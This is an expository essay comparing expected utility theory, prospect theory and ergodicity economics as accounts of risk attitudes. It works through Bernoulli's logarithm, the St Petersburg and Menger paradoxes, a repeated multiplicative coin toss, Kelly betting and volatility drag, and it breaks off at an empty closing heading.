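# Expected utility, prospect theory and the claim that non-ergodicity explains attitudes to risk

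## What a theory of risk attitudes has to explain

People's attitudes to risk show in the choices they make when the outcome is uncertain. Most people would refuse to stake a year's income on a coin toss, even if they stood to win noticeably more than they could lose. Many of the same people buy lottery tickets, which lose money on average, and insurance, which usually does too. For some three centuries, mathematicians, economists and psychologists have looked for a rule that explains such choices. Expected utility theory, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli set out in 1738, is the oldest answer still in wide use. Two psychologists introduced prospect theory in 1979. The most recent of the three is ergodicity economics, a research programme that the physicist Ole Peters leads from the London Mathematical Laboratory. According to ergodicity economics, much of what economists attribute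 to temperament follows from the way wealth grows over time.

### Gambles and what they are worth

A gamble, in this literature, need not involve a casino. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, define it as a set of possible changes in wealth, each with a probability, and point out that an insurance contract or an investment fits the definition as well as a lottery does. Take a small one: a fair coin pays 100 for heads and nothing for tails. To get its expected value, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results: ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. (No single toss ever pays 50.)

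Someone choosing between the toss and a sure sum that rises slowly from zero will at some point switch from the toss to the cash. The sum at which she is indifferent between them is her certainty equivalent. If it is below 50, she is risk averse, meaning that she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. If it is 50, she is risk neutral, and if it is higher, she is risk seeking. Economists call the gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent the risk premium. The HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion*, following the economist John Pratt, describes it as the most a person would give up to be rid of the risk. These terms describe people's choices but don't explain why they make them.

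The traditional next step is a utility function u(x), which assigns a number to each level of wealth x. On a graph with wealth along the bottom and utility up the side, the curve always rises, because more money is better than less, but it gets less steep as wealth increases. Such a curve is called concave. Suppose the person already owns 100, so the toss will leave her with either 100 or 200. The expected utility of the gamble is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining the points on the curve at 100 and 200. This midpoint is directly above 150, where the curve is higher than the line, so a sure 150 has more utility than a gamble that averages 150. The certainty equivalent is the level of wealth at which the curve is as high as the midpoint, and it is always less than 150. If the curve were straight, the certainty equivalent would be exactly 150 and there would be no risk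 aversion. If it were convex, growing steeper as wealth rises, the certainty equivalent would be more than 150 and the person would prefer the gamble to a sure 150.

With the logarithm, the function Bernoulli favoured, the numbers are easy to work out:

$$\tfrac12\ln 100+\tfrac12\ln 200=\ln\sqrt{100\times 200}\approx\ln 141.42$$

A sure wealth of 141.42 is therefore as good to her as the toss. Since she started with 100, her certainty equivalent is 41.42, and she would give up 8.58 of the expected 50 to avoid the risk. If she had started with 1,000, her certainty equivalent would be 48.81. Peters notes in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that a fixed sum of money is a large logarithmic change for a poor person and a small one for a rich person, so the rich person looks more willing to take risks even though both have the same utility function.

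The logarithm belongs to a family that economists call isoelastic utility, with a single parameter η (eta) for the degree of risk aversion:

$$u(x;\eta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}, & \eta\neq 1\\[2ex] \ln x, & \eta=1\end{cases}$$

At η = 0 the formula reduces to x − 1, a straight line, and the person ranks gambles by expected value. At η = 1 it is the logarithm. (The −1 and the division don't change which gamble ranks higher. They make the formula approach the logarithm smoothly as η approaches 1.) Here is what the same coin toss is worth to people with different values of η and different starting wealth.

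| η | Shape of u | Certainty equivalent, starting from 100 | Certainty equivalent, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | convex | 58.11 | 51.19 |
| 0 | straight line | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| ½ | concave (square root) | 45.71 | 49.40 |
| 1 | concave (logarithm) | 41.42 | 48.81 |
| 2 | concave | 33.33 | 47.62 |

If the stakes grow in proportion to wealth, the differences between the last two columns disappear. Someone with η = 1 values an even chance of doubling her wealth at about 41 per cent of that wealth, whether she owns a hundred or a million. This is why the family is also called constant relative risk aversion.

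### Two kinds of average

Expected value is also called the ensemble average, which suggests an average over many people at once, and that idea is central to the ergodicity debate. When a hundred thousand people each toss the coin once, at the same moment, their average payout will be close to 50. A time average is the average of a quantity along one history as that history grows long. If one person tosses the coin a hundred thousand times, the time average of her payouts will also be close to 50.

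The average across a population can differ from the average over one person's lifetime. Suppose a single coin toss at the start of adult life decides whether a person receives 100 a day or nothing from then on. The average income across the population is still 50 a day, but each person's own average is either 100 or zero. A less obvious difference can arise when wealth compounds, because expected wealth can grow while almost everyone gets poorer.

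In this debate, a quantity is ergodic if its time average equals its expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann require that the expected value stay constant over time and that the average along a single history converge to it with probability one. Payouts from repeated tosses meet both requirements, but the income that depends on one early toss does not. The running total of someone who tosses every day and saves the winnings isn't ergodic either, because its expected value rises by 50 a day. The daily *change* in her total, however, is ergodic. The same process can therefore contain both ergodic and non-ergodic quantities, and the method of ergodicity economics is to look for the ergodic ones.

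Mathematicians mean more by the word. *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines ergodicity as a property of a whole dynamical system, which consists of a space of possible states, a measure of the size of its regions, and a rule that moves the system from state to state. The system is ergodic if, for every integrable function of the state, the time average from almost every starting point equals the average over the space. This is the lowest of five levels in the hierarchy, and the highest is Bernoulli systems, which are as random as a coin toss. Peters and Adamou (2018) state in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that they use the term only for the equality of averages. In their sense, "wealth is not ergodic" is a fairly modest claim about one quantity in one model. Hardly anyone disputes it for wealth that grows, but there is disagreement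 about what it implies for decisions.

### Three accounts

In expected utility theory, a person adds each possible change to her present wealth, looks up the utility of the result, and weights it by its probability. She chooses the gamble with the highest total:

$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x+\Delta x_i)$$

The shape of u describes her whole attitude to risk, and her neighbour's u may have a different shape. Peters objects that an expected value is an average over copies of the person in parallel worlds, with whom she can share nothing. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that the theory ranks options, that the choice may be made by one person and only once, and that nobody has to receive the expected utility. They seem to be right on that narrow point. The best-known justification of the formula, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in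 1944, starts from conditions for preferences to be consistent and doesn't assume that the choice is repeated or that many people face it. It also places no restriction on the shape of u.

Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) changes both parts of the expected utility sum. It assigns value to gains and losses instead of final wealth, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. A person who owns 100 and one who owns 1,000 may then see the same coin toss in the same way, as a chance to gain 100. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function as concave for gains, convex for losses and steeper for losses. The decision weights are typically higher than the probabilities for rare outcomes and lower for likely ones. The theory can therefore represent attitudes to risk in more ways than expected utility theory can, through the curvature on either side of the reference point,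 the difference in steepness, and the weights. This helps it fit what people do, but it also leaves more to estimate.

Ergodicity economics begins with the rule by which wealth evolves. Under additive dynamics, each round adds a random amount to wealth; Peters and Adamou give the example of a worker with a wage and no savings. Under multiplicative dynamics, each round multiplies wealth by a random factor, as happens to someone who lives off investments. For a given rule, the theorist looks for a function of wealth, v(x), whose rate of change is ergodic, called the ergodicity transformation. The person then chooses whatever makes v grow fastest over time. Since v is x under additive dynamics and ln x under multiplicative dynamics, she behaves like an expected utility maximiser with η = 0 in the first setting and η = 1 in the second. The calculation includes no preference for or against risk,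 and Peters suggests that people may differ mainly in their circumstances.

### How people choose, how they should, and why

Much of the argument between these camps is at cross purposes, because a rule for choosing between gambles can answer different questions. A descriptive claim is about how people choose, and a normative claim is about how they should choose. *Bounded Rationality*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds prescriptive theories, which recommend choices to people with limited abilities, and it counts both explaining and predicting as descriptive. Here the two need to be separated, because an explanatory claim is about why people choose as they do, and a formula can predict choices very well without explaining them.

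The answers to how people choose and how they ought to choose are surprisingly independent. Kahneman and Tversky criticise expected utility theory "as a descriptive model", and a reader could accept all their findings and still think that people ought to maximise expected utility. Doctor and colleagues make both a normative and an empirical objection to the growth rule, and either could be right without the other. The normative objection is that, in a constructed case with three rounds, the rule favours certain ruin over a better than 99.9 per cent chance of multiplying one's wealth a thousandfold. The empirical objection is that people habitually underestimate exponential growth, which makes it doubtful that growth rates guide their choices. Peters and Gell-Mann offer growth maximisation both as a first model of human behaviour and as a new definition of rationality, so evidence for one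 is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

Ergodicity economics has the most to gain on the question of explanation. Suppose an economist watches someone turn down gambles, finds that η = 1 fits her choices, and then says she turned them down because her η is 1. This explanation is circular. A value of η fitted to one set of choices may predict the next set, but it doesn't explain why η is 1 and not 0 or 5. To explain the transformation, a theory would have to predict its shape from something that can be measured without looking at the choices.

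A portfolio problem in Toda (2023), *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, illustrates the difference. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ, whose price moves by random percentages. The growth rule puts a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Expected utility theory with isoelastic utility gives (μ − r)/(ησ²), where η is her relative risk aversion. If the risky asset returns 4 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20 per cent, σ² is 0.04 and a growth maximiser invests everything in the risky asset. If a real investor puts in only half, the growth rule is wrong about her. Expected utility theory can fit her choice by setting η = 2, because, as Toda says, nobody can observe that coefficient directly. The theory can still be refuted, because with η fixed at 2 it predicts that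 her share will fall to a quarter if the variance doubles. Toda argues that the growth rule offers few testable predictions beyond problems like this one and doesn't address how people spread their spending over a lifetime.

Peters and Adamou think their approach meets the demand for an independent measurement, because circumstances impose the dynamics on a person. The theorist can therefore know the growth-optimal utility function before that person has chosen anything, and if the dynamics change, the person's apparent utility function should change too. They contrast this with the older theories by quoting *Risky Curves*, a 2014 book by the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues. *Risky Curves* reports that parameters fitted to one set of choices are of little use for predicting others.

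Two things complicate the claim. First, it assumes that people want to maximise long-run growth, or at least that they do maximise it, and this does not follow from any equation for the evolution of wealth. Second, Peters and Adamou also reason from utility functions back to wealth dynamics. They prove that practically any smooth, steadily rising utility function would be growth-optimal under some wealth dynamics, and they suggest reading a person's observed utility function as a sign of the situation she believes she is in. If an economist infers those beliefs from her choices, the explanation is circular again, with "perceived dynamics" in place of "taste for risk". The explanation has force only where someone knows the dynamics beforehand, from the rules of a game, the terms of an investment or the design of an experiment.

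## The St Petersburg game and Bernoulli's logarithm

In September 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel, posed a puzzle to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had written a French book on games of chance. In his letter, which opens the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), a player throws a die until a six comes up. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and nearly everyone since has used the coin. Peter tosses it until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats if on the second, 4 if on the third, and doubles the payment for each further toss. The puzzle is how much the game is worth to Paul.

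| Heads first comes on toss | Probability | Prize in ducats | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| 2 | ¼ | 2 | ½ |
| 3 | ⅛ | 4 | ½ |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | ½ |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | ½ |

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every line adds half a ducat to the expected value:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\times 2^{n-1}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\cdots=\infty$$

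(For the version with the die, Nicolas's algebra gave an expected value of minus a quarter of a coin. He suggested, with some embarrassment, that this might stand for something more than infinite.)

Since the 1650s mathematicians had treated the expected value of a gamble as its fair price. By that rule Paul should pay any finite sum for a single game, although half the time he would get 1 ducat back and his chance of winning more than 20 is 1 in 32. The expected value reaches even 20 ducats only if we count every prize up to the fortieth toss, where the prize is about 550 billion ducats and the probability of winning it is about one in a trillion. Nicolas and Cramer agreed that nobody of good sense would give 20 coins for the game, though neither had tested this. The rule's advice seems absurd, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, it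 involves no logical contradiction.

### Cramer's square root and Nicolas's small probabilities

Cramer thought that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. He first supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ ducats, about 17 million, was worth no more to him than 2²⁴. The first 24 lines of the table then contribute 12 ducats and all the rest together contribute 1, so the game is worth 13. He also tried letting the value of a sum grow as its square root:

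$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\sqrt{2^{n-1}}\approx 1.707,\qquad 1.707^2\approx 2.9$$

A sure 2.9 ducats has the same square-root value as the game, and Cramer thought this closer than 13 to what people would pay.

Nicolas was not satisfied. He replied that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they are almost certain to lose most of the money, and they treat a very small chance of a great prize as no chance at all. If Paul ignores every prize above 8 ducats, the game is worth 2 ducats. But Nicolas admitted that he couldn't say where a probability becomes small enough to ignore. Cramer answered that he had wanted a reason to persuade himself and had never tried to guess other people's reasons. The two men were already addressing different questions, since Nicolas was explaining how people choose and Cramer was considering how a sensible person should.

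Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, varied the maximum length of the game in an experiment and found some support for Nicolas's guess that people neglect small probabilities. Prospect theory instead gives rare outcomes extra weight, which can make the paradox worse. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a gain x grows as x^0.88, while the weight on a small probability p shrinks only about as fast as p^0.61. Each further toss therefore multiplies the value of the prize by 1.84 and divides its weight by about 1.53, so the contributions, which were all equal in the table above, now grow by about a fifth each time. A value function with an upper limit would prevent this, as the encyclopedia article *St. Petersburg paradox* notes. However, Tversky and Kahneman fitted their parameters to gambles with no probabilities below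 1 per cent, so the formula may fail for probabilities as small as one in a trillion.

### From a small gain to a logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, was working in St Petersburg when he heard of the problem. His solution, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), begins with a poor man who holds a lottery ticket that pays nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability. Bernoulli thinks the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. If so, the worth of a gamble depends on who owns it, so Bernoulli averages utility instead of money.

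To find the shape of the utility function, he considers a very small gain dx by someone with wealth x. He assumes that the gain in utility is proportional to dx and inversely proportional to x:

$$du=\frac{dx}{x}\quad\Rightarrow\quad u(x)=\ln x+\text{constant}$$

An extra ducat then adds about ten times as much utility for someone with 100 ducats as for someone with 1,000, and every doubling of wealth adds the same amount. (Bernoulli also has a constant multiplying the right-hand side, but it cancels when he compares gambles.)

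Suppose Paul has wealth x and already holds the right to play. His certainty equivalent, S, satisfies

$$\ln(x+S)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(x+2^{n-1}\right)$$

The sum on the right is finite. When the prize doubles, its logarithm rises by at most ln 2, which is too little to make up for the halving of the probability. Bernoulli writes the same thing without logarithms, as a product of roots:

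$$S=\sqrt{x+1}\cdot\sqrt[4]{x+2}\cdot\sqrt[8]{x+4}\cdot\sqrt[16]{x+8}\cdots-x$$

The product is the geometric mean of Paul's possible final fortunes, weighted by their probabilities. If Paul has no wealth, S is exactly 2 ducats. Bernoulli gives S as roughly 3 ducats for a fortune of 10, 4 for 100 and 6 for 1,000. More exact values are 3.04, 4.39 and 5.97. Paul would need a fortune of nearly 300 billion ducats for the game to be worth 20 ducats to him.

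The assumption about small gains is psychological, since it concerns the benefit a person gets from money, and Bernoulli calls it only "highly probable". His main argument for it compares a man who owns 100,000 ducats and has an income of 5,000 with another who has the same numbers of half-ducats. He says a ducat means to the richer man what a half-ducat means to the poorer one, so a gain of one ducat is worth twice as much to the poorer man. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it takes for granted that only proportions matter, which does not hold for Cramer's square root. If wealth grows a hundredfold, an extra ducat is worth a tenth as much under the square root and a hundredth as much under the logarithm. Bernoulli can't have thought that everything depended on the logarithm, since he was delighted with Cramer's theory and called its agreement with his own miraculous.

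He also allowed exceptions. A rich prisoner who needs 2,000 ducats more to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man does. He counted earning power as wealth, even a beggar's talent for begging, so by his definition only someone who is starving has nothing. The figure of 2 ducats for a penniless Paul is therefore a limiting case. He cited everyday experience and examples from trade, such as a merchant deciding whether to insure a cargo, but he measured nothing. Nicolas, writing in 1732, found the theory ingenious but thought it failed to address what one player fairly owes another. He considered the pleasure either player gets from money irrelevant to that question.

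### The price to sell and the price to buy

S is the least that Paul would accept for a game he already owns. Buying the game is a slightly different problem, because Paul has to pay first and every one of his possible final fortunes is lower by the price. The most he should pay, B, leaves his expected utility where it was before he bought:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(x-B+2^{n-1}\right)=\ln x$$

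With 10 ducats, Paul would sell his place in the game for 3.04 but pay no more than 2.88 for it. Paying 2.88 would leave him with 7.12, and someone with 7.12 ducats would sell at 2.88. Daniel Bernoulli gives both equations in his last numbered paragraph, where he remarks that the two prices differ somewhat and that for a large fortune the difference is too small to matter.

Peters nevertheless accuses him of contradicting himself over the price. The accusation, which Peters, in *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738*, sets out step by step, concerns an earlier passage about how large a stake C a person should venture. There Bernoulli balances the utility lost with the stake against the expected utility of the prizes:

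$$\ln x-\ln(x-C)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(x+2^{n-1}\right)-\ln x$$

The right-hand side treats the prizes as if Paul had paid nothing for them. For the St Petersburg game the three equations give these results, in ducats:

| Paul's wealth | Selling price S | Buying price B | Stake C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.04 | 2.88 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 4.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.97 | 5.97 | 5.94 |

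Peters is right that the stake equation is a bad rule for buying tickets. He applies it to a guaranteed prize, where it implies that someone with 10 ducats should pay no more than 5 for a certain 10, which is silly. He is also right that it disagrees with the buyer's equation later in the same paper.

But Bernoulli may not have meant the rule for tickets. He applies it to an even bet in which the player either wins one sum or loses another. The player gives up the stake only if he loses, and for such a bet the rule agrees exactly with expected utility. For the St Petersburg game Bernoulli uses the buyer's equation, which sets the expected net change in logarithmic utility to zero. Yet Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, writes that Bernoulli "did not calculate the expected net change in logarithmic utility", and in *Doing a Laplace* Peters credits the French mathematician Pierre-Simon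 Laplace with quietly correcting this in 1814. *The trouble with Bernoulli 1738* acknowledges the equation but treats it as an approximation to the stake rule. The approximation in Bernoulli's text is a different one, in which he uses the selling price in place of the buying price when the fortune is large. Peters has found a carelessly worded general rule, but none of Bernoulli's figures for the game depend on it.

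### The logarithm without utility

There is another way to reach the buyer's equation. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, leaves money as it is and changes the kind of average. If Paul pays B and heads first comes on toss n, his wealth is multiplied by

$$r_n=\frac{x-B+2^{n-1}}{x}$$

Suppose he faces equivalent gambles over and over. The factors multiply, and in the long run his wealth grows at a rate per round of

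$$g=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln r_n=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(x-B+2^{n-1}\right)-\ln x$$

Paul should buy if g is positive. Setting g = 0 gives the buyer's equation again, so with 10 ducats he should still pay at most 2.88. Nobody could tell from the price Paul offers for this game whether he has logarithmic utility or wants his wealth to grow.

The new derivation adds a reason for using the logarithm, which is that wealth compounds. Peters rejects the square root, which Bernoulli accepted as an alternative, because the expected square root of a growth factor does not correspond to long-run growth.

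The rules of the game don't imply that wealth multiplies, since Peter's prizes are fixed numbers of ducats. If Paul plays the same game every day and adds the winnings to his savings, the dynamics are additive. For additive dynamics, the rule in ergodicity economics is also to choose by expected value, which is infinite here. (The average payout grows very slowly with the number of games, and over a million games it would typically be around ten ducats.) The factors r keep the same probabilities only if the prices and prizes change in proportion to Paul's wealth or he keeps meeting the game at the same level of wealth. Peters assumes that people do face equivalent decisions again over a long enough time, and he defends multiplication as a general feature of wealth because people can invest what they gain.

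Nicolas, however, had asked in a letter of 1730 what a man obliged to play once should pay, *hic et nunc* (here and now), to get out of it. Peters concedes that Nicolas's first letter mentions no repetition, but suggests that people's intuitions come from a life, and an evolutionary past, full of repeated risks. That may well be true, but it is a psychological hypothesis, and the low prices people are said to offer for this game can't be evidence for it because they are what it has to explain.

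### Menger's faster-growing prizes

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that the logarithm resolves the problem when prizes double, but not when they grow fast enough. If a utility function is unbounded, meaning that it rises past every limit as wealth grows, some sum of money always has a utility of 2ⁿ. Suppose Peter pays that sum when heads first comes on toss n. Each toss then adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the player should apparently pay any finite price. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper bound. Several leading economists accepted this, and Paul Samuelson called the paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism".

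Peters and Gell-Mann say the argument is invalid because it ignores how the logarithm behaves near bankruptcy. Their objection is easiest to judge with an example in which Peter pays exp(2ⁿ) ducats and Paul has a fortune of 100.

| Heads first comes on toss | Probability | Prize in ducats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 7.39 |
| 2 | ¼ | 54.60 |
| 3 | ⅛ | 2,981 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 1/32 | 79 trillion |

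If Paul pays P for a ticket, his expected utility is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln\left(100-P+e^{2^n}\right)$$

From the fourth toss on, each term is almost exactly 1, so the sum is infinite, as Menger said. But the first term is defined only if 100 − P + 7.39 is positive. As P approaches 107.39, this term falls towards minus infinity, and at any higher price Paul could end up owing money, where the logarithm is undefined. Logarithmic utility therefore sets a ceiling on what Paul will pay, equal to his wealth plus the smallest prize. Peters and Gell-Mann are right about that, and the conclusion that he would pay any finite price is wrong. Menger's example was also badly chosen. He multiplied the prizes by the player's wealth, so the smallest was about 6.4 times the player's fortune and the player could safely stake everything. Peters reports that the journal rejected his correction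 as true but irrelevant to economics.

The ceiling is only a limited defence of logarithmic utility. At a price of 107.38, which Paul could pay only by borrowing, he has an even chance of finishing with a hundredth of a ducat, yet his expected utility is still infinite. The ceiling also disappears if he already owns the ticket, so Menger's argument still holds for a seller. With no price to subtract, no term in his expected utility tends to minus infinity, and no sure sum is enough to make him sell. He would turn down a trillion ducats, although the ticket pays less than nine million in fifteen cases out of sixteen. Daniel Bernoulli also introduced the original paradox in terms of selling, reporting that any reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

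Peters and Gell-Mann also reply that the amount of money in the world is limited, so there is no need to limit its utility. Suppose the game is void, with any ticket price refunded, if the first five tosses are all tails. The largest prize is then 79 trillion ducats and the expected value about 2.5 trillion. With logarithmic utility and 100 ducats, Paul would sell his ticket for about 750, which seems rather modest. As a buyer, though, he would pay nearly 105, more than he owns, and half the time he would be left with under 3 ducats. Menger thought no normal person would risk that much. Some people surely would for a one-in-sixteen chance of 8.9 million ducats, but it's not obvious that they should.

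Peters doesn't defend such a purchase either. The growth rule assumes that Paul can play equivalent games as often as he likes and recover from his losses. Peters calls a game like Menger's a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and thinks mathematics has little to offer on it. A bounded utility function gives a price for the single game, but someone has to choose the bound. In Cramer's version of the original game, each doubling of the limit raises the price by half a ducat, and Cramer chose 2²⁴ because it made the calculation easier.

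## A repeated coin toss and the growth of wealth over time

The growth rule is easier to judge in a repeatable game without astronomical prizes. The standard example in ergodicity economics is a fair coin toss that adds 50 per cent to the player's wealth on heads and takes away 40 per cent on tails. Someone with 100 has either 150 or 60 after one round, which is 105 on average. If she ranks gambles by expected value, she will accept the toss every time, because each round multiplies her expected wealth by 1.05.

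Two rounds can produce four equally likely sequences. Two heads leave her with 225, two tails with 36, and one of each with 90, whichever comes first. The average is 110.25, but she loses money in three of the four sequences. A head and a tail multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long series about half the tosses are heads, so her wealth falls by about a tenth every two rounds, which is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round.

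For players who each start with 100, the mean and the median soon have little to do with each other:

| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% |

The mean can rise while nearly everyone gets poorer because a few players become enormously rich. After 100 rounds, a player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead and at least 62 to own more than the mean. About 1 per cent of players get 62 or more, and they account for about 98 per cent of the expected wealth. Half of the expected wealth belongs to players with 72 heads or more, who are about one in 160,000 and own at least 290 million each. A group of a thousand would almost certainly include none of these players, so its average would normally be far below the mean of 13,150. Peters and Gell-Mann note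 that a group sharing its winnings would have to grow exponentially with the number of rounds for its members to receive the expected value.

In his talk *Ergodicity Economics*, Peters invited his listeners to play and remarked that by now almost nobody wants to. Many of them already knew the example, so this is weak evidence about people in general. Nor would a refusal favour the growth rule over expected utility theory, because someone with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 100 regards the toss as equivalent to a sure wealth of √(150 × 60) ≈ 94.87, and so turns down even a single round.

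### How much to stake

The game as described puts all of the player's wealth at risk every time. Suppose instead that she stakes a fraction f of it and keeps the rest safe. Heads then multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, and her long-run growth rate per round is the average of the two logarithms:

$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f)$$

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero:

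$$\frac{0.5}{1+0.5f}=\frac{0.4}{1-0.4f}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.5-0.2f=0.4+0.2f\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=0.25$$

If she stakes a quarter of her wealth, heads multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and tails multiplies it by 0.9. One head and one tail now leave her 1.25 per cent richer. Here are the results of different stakes after 100 rounds, again starting from 100.

| Share staked each round | Long-run factor per round | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having more than 100 |
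|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.006 | 346 | 186 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1,181 | 100 | 46% |
| 75% | 0.981 | 3,970 | 15 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.949 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, so a player who maximises expected wealth stakes everything. The median is highest when she stakes a quarter of her wealth each round. If she stakes half, a head and a tail cancel out (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and anyone who regularly stakes more than half will lose almost all her money if she plays for long enough. Even among players who stake a quarter, nearly a third have less after 100 rounds than they started with.

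The Kelly criterion is the rule of betting the fraction of one's wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked it out for a gambler with inside information. When bets are repeated, the rule maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth for someone who can choose how much to bet.

### Additive and multiplicative repetition

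In everyday life, people already use different growth rates for different purposes. To compare a job that pays 12,000 dollars a year with one that pays 2,000 a month, an example from Peters, we work out dollars per unit of time. To compare a savings account that pays 4 per cent a year with one that pays 1 per cent a month, we work out a rate of exponential growth. Both are cases of the same expression,

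$$g=\frac{\Delta v(x)}{\Delta t}$$

where v is x for the salary and ln x for the savings. The function has to be one for which the rate doesn't depend on how much money has already built up. When chance comes in, the rate varies from round to round, but the possible changes in v and their probabilities should still be the same at every level of wealth.

Take the additive case first. Imagine a coin that pays 50 on heads and costs 40 on tails, however rich or poor the player is. Her wealth after T rounds is her starting wealth plus the sum of the changes, so

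$$\frac{x_T-x_0}{T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta x_t\;\longrightarrow\;\langle\Delta x\rangle=\tfrac12(50)-\tfrac12(40)=5$$

The angle brackets stand for the expected value, and the arrow represents the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent changes approaches the expected change. Wealth does not have to be transformed here, so a player who wants the fastest growth picks the gamble with the highest expected value.

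Under multiplicative dynamics, wealth after T rounds is a product of random factors, x_T = x₀r₁r₂…r_T. The change in money in any round depends on how much money there is, so its average doesn't settle. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies again:

$$\frac{\ln x_T-\ln x_0}{T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln r_t\;\longrightarrow\;\langle\ln r\rangle=\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6\approx-0.053$$

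For a factor r to have the same effect on v at every level of wealth, v(rx) − v(x) must not depend on x. Its slope with respect to x is then zero, so r·v′(rx) = v′(x), and setting x = 1 gives v′(r) = v′(1)/r. Only the logarithm and its rescaled versions have this slope. The same reasoning for a fixed gain d gives v′(x + d) = v′(x), so the slope never changes and v is a straight line.

Peters and Gell-Mann run a single sequence of heads and tails through both rules, and the two histories of wealth soon part company. Over 100 tosses, an additive player who starts with 100 makes money if she gets at least 45 heads, whereas a multiplicative player needs 56. About 73 per cent of all sequences have between 45 and 55 heads, and in every one of them the additive player ends up richer and the multiplicative player poorer. (The additive player may have to go into debt on the way. Three tails at the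 start would leave her owing 20.)

At a wealth of 100, however, the two players face the same first toss, a gain of 50 or a loss of 40. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore regard a gamble as incomplete until someone specifies how it repeats. They set aside one-off bets, such as one made by someone who will die right after the coin lands, because what people win or lose today normally affects what they can do tomorrow.

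### The cost of volatility

Most investors face returns that fluctuate all the time. The usual model for them is geometric Brownian motion:

$$dx=x(\mu\,dt+\sigma\,dW)$$

Over a short time dt, wealth changes by the fraction μ dt + σ dW, where dW is the source of the randomness. This fraction has mean μ dt and standard deviation σ√dt. Expected wealth, the ensemble average, grows at the rate μ. A single investor's wealth grows in the long run at the rate μ − σ²/2.

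The difference arises because equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel. Peters, in *Ergodicity economics*, his history of the field, takes an example from the mathematician William Allen Whitworth, who in 1870 considered a repeated toss for plus or minus 10 per cent. The expected change is zero, yet a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the player loses about 0.5 per cent a round. That is half of 0.1². For any small percentage s,

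$$\tfrac12\ln(1+s)+\tfrac12\ln(1-s)\approx-\frac{s^2}{2}$$

Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random processes, adds up these small losses in continuous time:

$$d\ln x=\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)dt+\sigma\,dW$$

An investment with an expected return of 5 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent therefore grows at 3 per cent a year in the long run. If its volatility were 40 per cent, it would shrink at 3 per cent a year, although its expected value would still grow at 5 per cent. Under additive dynamics, volatility does not reduce the long-run rate, which is the expected change.

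The formula is a good approximation even for the coin toss, where the steps are large. The toss has a mean return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 45 per cent, so the formula gives a growth rate of about −0.051, compared with the exact −0.053. The portfolio problem that Toda uses, which the economist Robert Merton solved in 1969, gives almost the same best stake as the exact calculation. If the money she keeps back earns nothing, the share that maximises growth is μ/σ² = 0.05/0.45², or 24.7 per cent.

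### From a dynamic to a utility function and back

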